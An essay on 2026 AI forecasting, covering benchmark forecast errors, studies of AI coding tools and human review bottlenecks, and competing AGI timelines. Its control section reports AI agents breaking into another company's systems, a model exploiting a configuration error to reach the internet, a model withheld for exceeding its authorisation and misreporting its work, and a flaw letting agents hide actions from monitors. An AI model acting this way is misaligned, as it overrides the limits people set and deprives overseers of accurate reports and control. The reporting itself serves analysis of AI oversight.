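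The forecasters still should have allowed for a lucky result, because the question asked for the best score anyone would achieve. Low scores on a test can also rise suddenly. A system that solves one problem in 15 has odds of 1 to 14 of solving a given problem. If those odds doubled every four months, they would reach 8 to 14 after a year, which is equivalent to a score of 36 percent. Someone who expected the score itself to double in a year would predict only 13 percent.

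A panel's median also hides a lot of disagreement. The most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. It also reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence.

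Recent AI forecasts have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* and the respondents to Epoch AI's survey both expected higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than AI systems achieved, while a panel of specialists underestimated progress on four tests. These cases don't show a constant bias that forecasters could correct by shifting every date by the same amount. The panel's underestimates also count against the view that all AI timelines are hype.

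### From written code to finished products

To predict AI's economic effects from its capabilities, forecasters need to know how much of the work it speeds up. Programming is a good test case because programmers adopted AI early and their software records each stage of the work.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combined public activity on the site with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

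| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and later human work. The elasticity would be zero if more of one input were useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes, and high if either could easily replace the other.

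A simple case shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Suppose that a stage of production depends equally on code, A, and human effort, H, and that both start at 1. With this elasticity, the output is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code and people work as before, output rises by 21 percent. If AI supplies unlimited code, output rises by only 26 percent. This limit resembles Amdahl's law, but it is lower because the formula behind these figures keeps human effort fixed. Output would rise more if developers used the time they saved on writing code to review more of it.

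The number of releases may also understate the benefit, since one release can contain more new features than before. The comparison with a year earlier could reflect other changes in how people use GitHub, though Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. They also looked at four large app marketplaces, where more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, with sharp increases on two. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data don't show which, and they don't cover software that companies write for internal use.

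*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed per month within a year. Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month to 44.3, and the firm reached its target in the tenth month.

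An ambitious timeline can therefore prove right, especially when the person who sets it can give everyone unlimited access to the tools. But AI may not have caused all of the increase. The main estimate in He et al. is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46 and that changes across the company account for the rest. Under two stricter methods, the average effect of adoption was 14 to 18 percent, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The gain was also concentrated in newer code. In projects started before 2022, it was about 12 percent and could have been due to chance.

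The extra work fell to the reviewers. Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Careful human review was therefore a bottleneck that AI did not speed up. The company got past it mainly by having software do more of the reviewing.

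It is unclear whether this was safe. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but such counts miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers disagree about what to do next. Some think human review keeps AI from delivering the promised gains, and the company StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid people to review code at all. Others think a person must remain responsible at every step. Forecasters who side with the first group will expect the bottleneck to disappear soon, while those who side with the second will expect it to last as long as people read no faster than they do now.

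Outside software, there is less evidence that AI has had a large effect on profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Eighty percent of those who use AI at work said it had made them more productive. The share of large companies using AI agents beyond trials rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. But only 37 percent of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

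A flat share doesn't show that profits were flat, because a company that gained a little last year and a lot this year counts the same in both years. The answers are also opinions, and McKinsey sells advice on how to get more out of AI. Still, the survey allows one check of an earlier forecast. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share now report a reduction. Even so, a larger share, 39 percent, expect a reduction in the coming year.

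Economic forecasts about AI have also been too low. The leading AI companies' 2025 revenue was about twice what Epoch AI's respondents had predicted. That revenue is customers' spending, which can grow quickly well before customers profit from what they bought. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while output per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

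### Control as a present bottleneck

An AI agent that writes good code can still be unusable if it does things nobody authorised. This became a practical problem for OpenAI in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August.

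A broader pause followed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October without internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research systems. They found several previously unknown ways out, which the company says it fixed before training resumed.

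In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. As with early aeroplanes, the problem was control rather than power. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet safety standards.

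The delay turned out to be short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Users waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than they would have for an October release.

Even so, OpenAI may not have solved the problem. The company itself decided that the new model was good enough, while it was raising money and days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its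 released products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. As with driverless cars, the most important failures may also be too rare to show up in a few weeks of testing.

A halt on release and a halt on training affect timelines differently. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, customers lost access, but the company kept the model and what it had learned from building it. If GPT-6.2 builds on that work, the halt delayed the use of AI much more than it delayed progress in capability. It could still have slowed later models a little by reducing revenue and user feedback.

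The September pause stopped training and internal use, so it could directly delay progress in capability, but it lasted only 11 days. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, the pause took up a tenth of the doubling time, and the best system's horizon would be about 7 percent shorter than without it. Adding the two weeks in August brings the reduction to about 15 percent. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers could plan experiments and engineers could install computers while the models were idle.

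Lasting restrictions could delay progress more than pauses. If working without internet access and with closer monitoring made research 10 percent slower, progress after two years would be about two and a half months behind, three times the combined length of both pauses. Nobody outside the company knows the real figure, and better security might even save time by preventing further incidents.

Halts can lead observers to expect too little or too much of AI. No new Astra model was released publicly between early September and mid-November, so anyone following only public releases might have concluded that progress had stalled. An observer judging by test scores alone would have expected GPT-6.1 to be in general use by October. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out such halts, so even voluntary pauses make its dates somewhat too early.

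### The forecasts of 2026

Forecasts of advanced AI published in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. The table compares calculations by the AI Futures Project with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a prediction, and from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's dates come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June.

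| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | the Automated Coder, which the leading AI company would keep over its human programmers | mid-2027, at 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027* |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general AI": one system passes a Turing test, a reading test and a maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, in *Broad Timelines* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 (median) |
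| Metaculus, July 2026 | "general AI": one system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters on the panel, spring 2026 | AI better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
| Experts on the panel, spring 2026 | the same | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |

The dates differ partly because the forecasts define their targets differently. The two Metaculus questions have about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, and their dates are four years apart. If the two groups largely overlap, that gap mostly reflects how much harder the second set of tests is. For example, assembling a model car requires a capable robot hand, which a system that only reads and writes does not need. The mid-2027 date is for a company's choice about its programmers, so it could be right even if AGI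 were still decades away.

The panel's dates, including 2050, are also conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80 percent chance. If that figure is taken at face value, the overall chance reaches one half only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which must be later than 2050. The need for most panellists to agree could add further delay.

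Most of the gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and the panel's must come from how they read the evidence, because their definitions don't differ enough to explain it. Both forecasts concern AI that can do nearly all mental work. His standard is higher in one respect, since he requires AI to match top experts, while the panel requires it to beat 90 percent of professionals. The panel requires success in every occupation and he allows a few exceptions, but AI probably wouldn't need another twenty years to master those last few.

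The main disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. The institute wrote its programming question partly to learn about this, because some experts expect AI that improves AI research to make capabilities grow extremely fast. If AI systems take over the whole process, including the checking, there may be no human stage left to slow it down. The company that handed most of its reviewing to software within a year is slight evidence for this. But developers who produced 17 times as much code released only 30 percent more software, which suggests that the remaining human work can limit the whole process for a long time.

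A panellist could therefore admit that she was wrong about the programming test and reasonably keep her date of 2050, if she thinks office work depends on judgment and reliability that the test doesn't measure. Kokotajlo could accept all of Demirer and colleagues' results and keep his date of 2030, because their data cover tools that people still supervise. The earliest test will be the AI Futures Project's date for the Automated Coder. If AI companies still depend heavily on human programmers at the end of 2027, that will count against the fast view, although the company closest to the threshold may not announce that it has crossed it. The Metaculus questions count a system only once someone has publicly announced it, so if a company built one and kept it secret, the date on Metaculus would be later than the date it was built.
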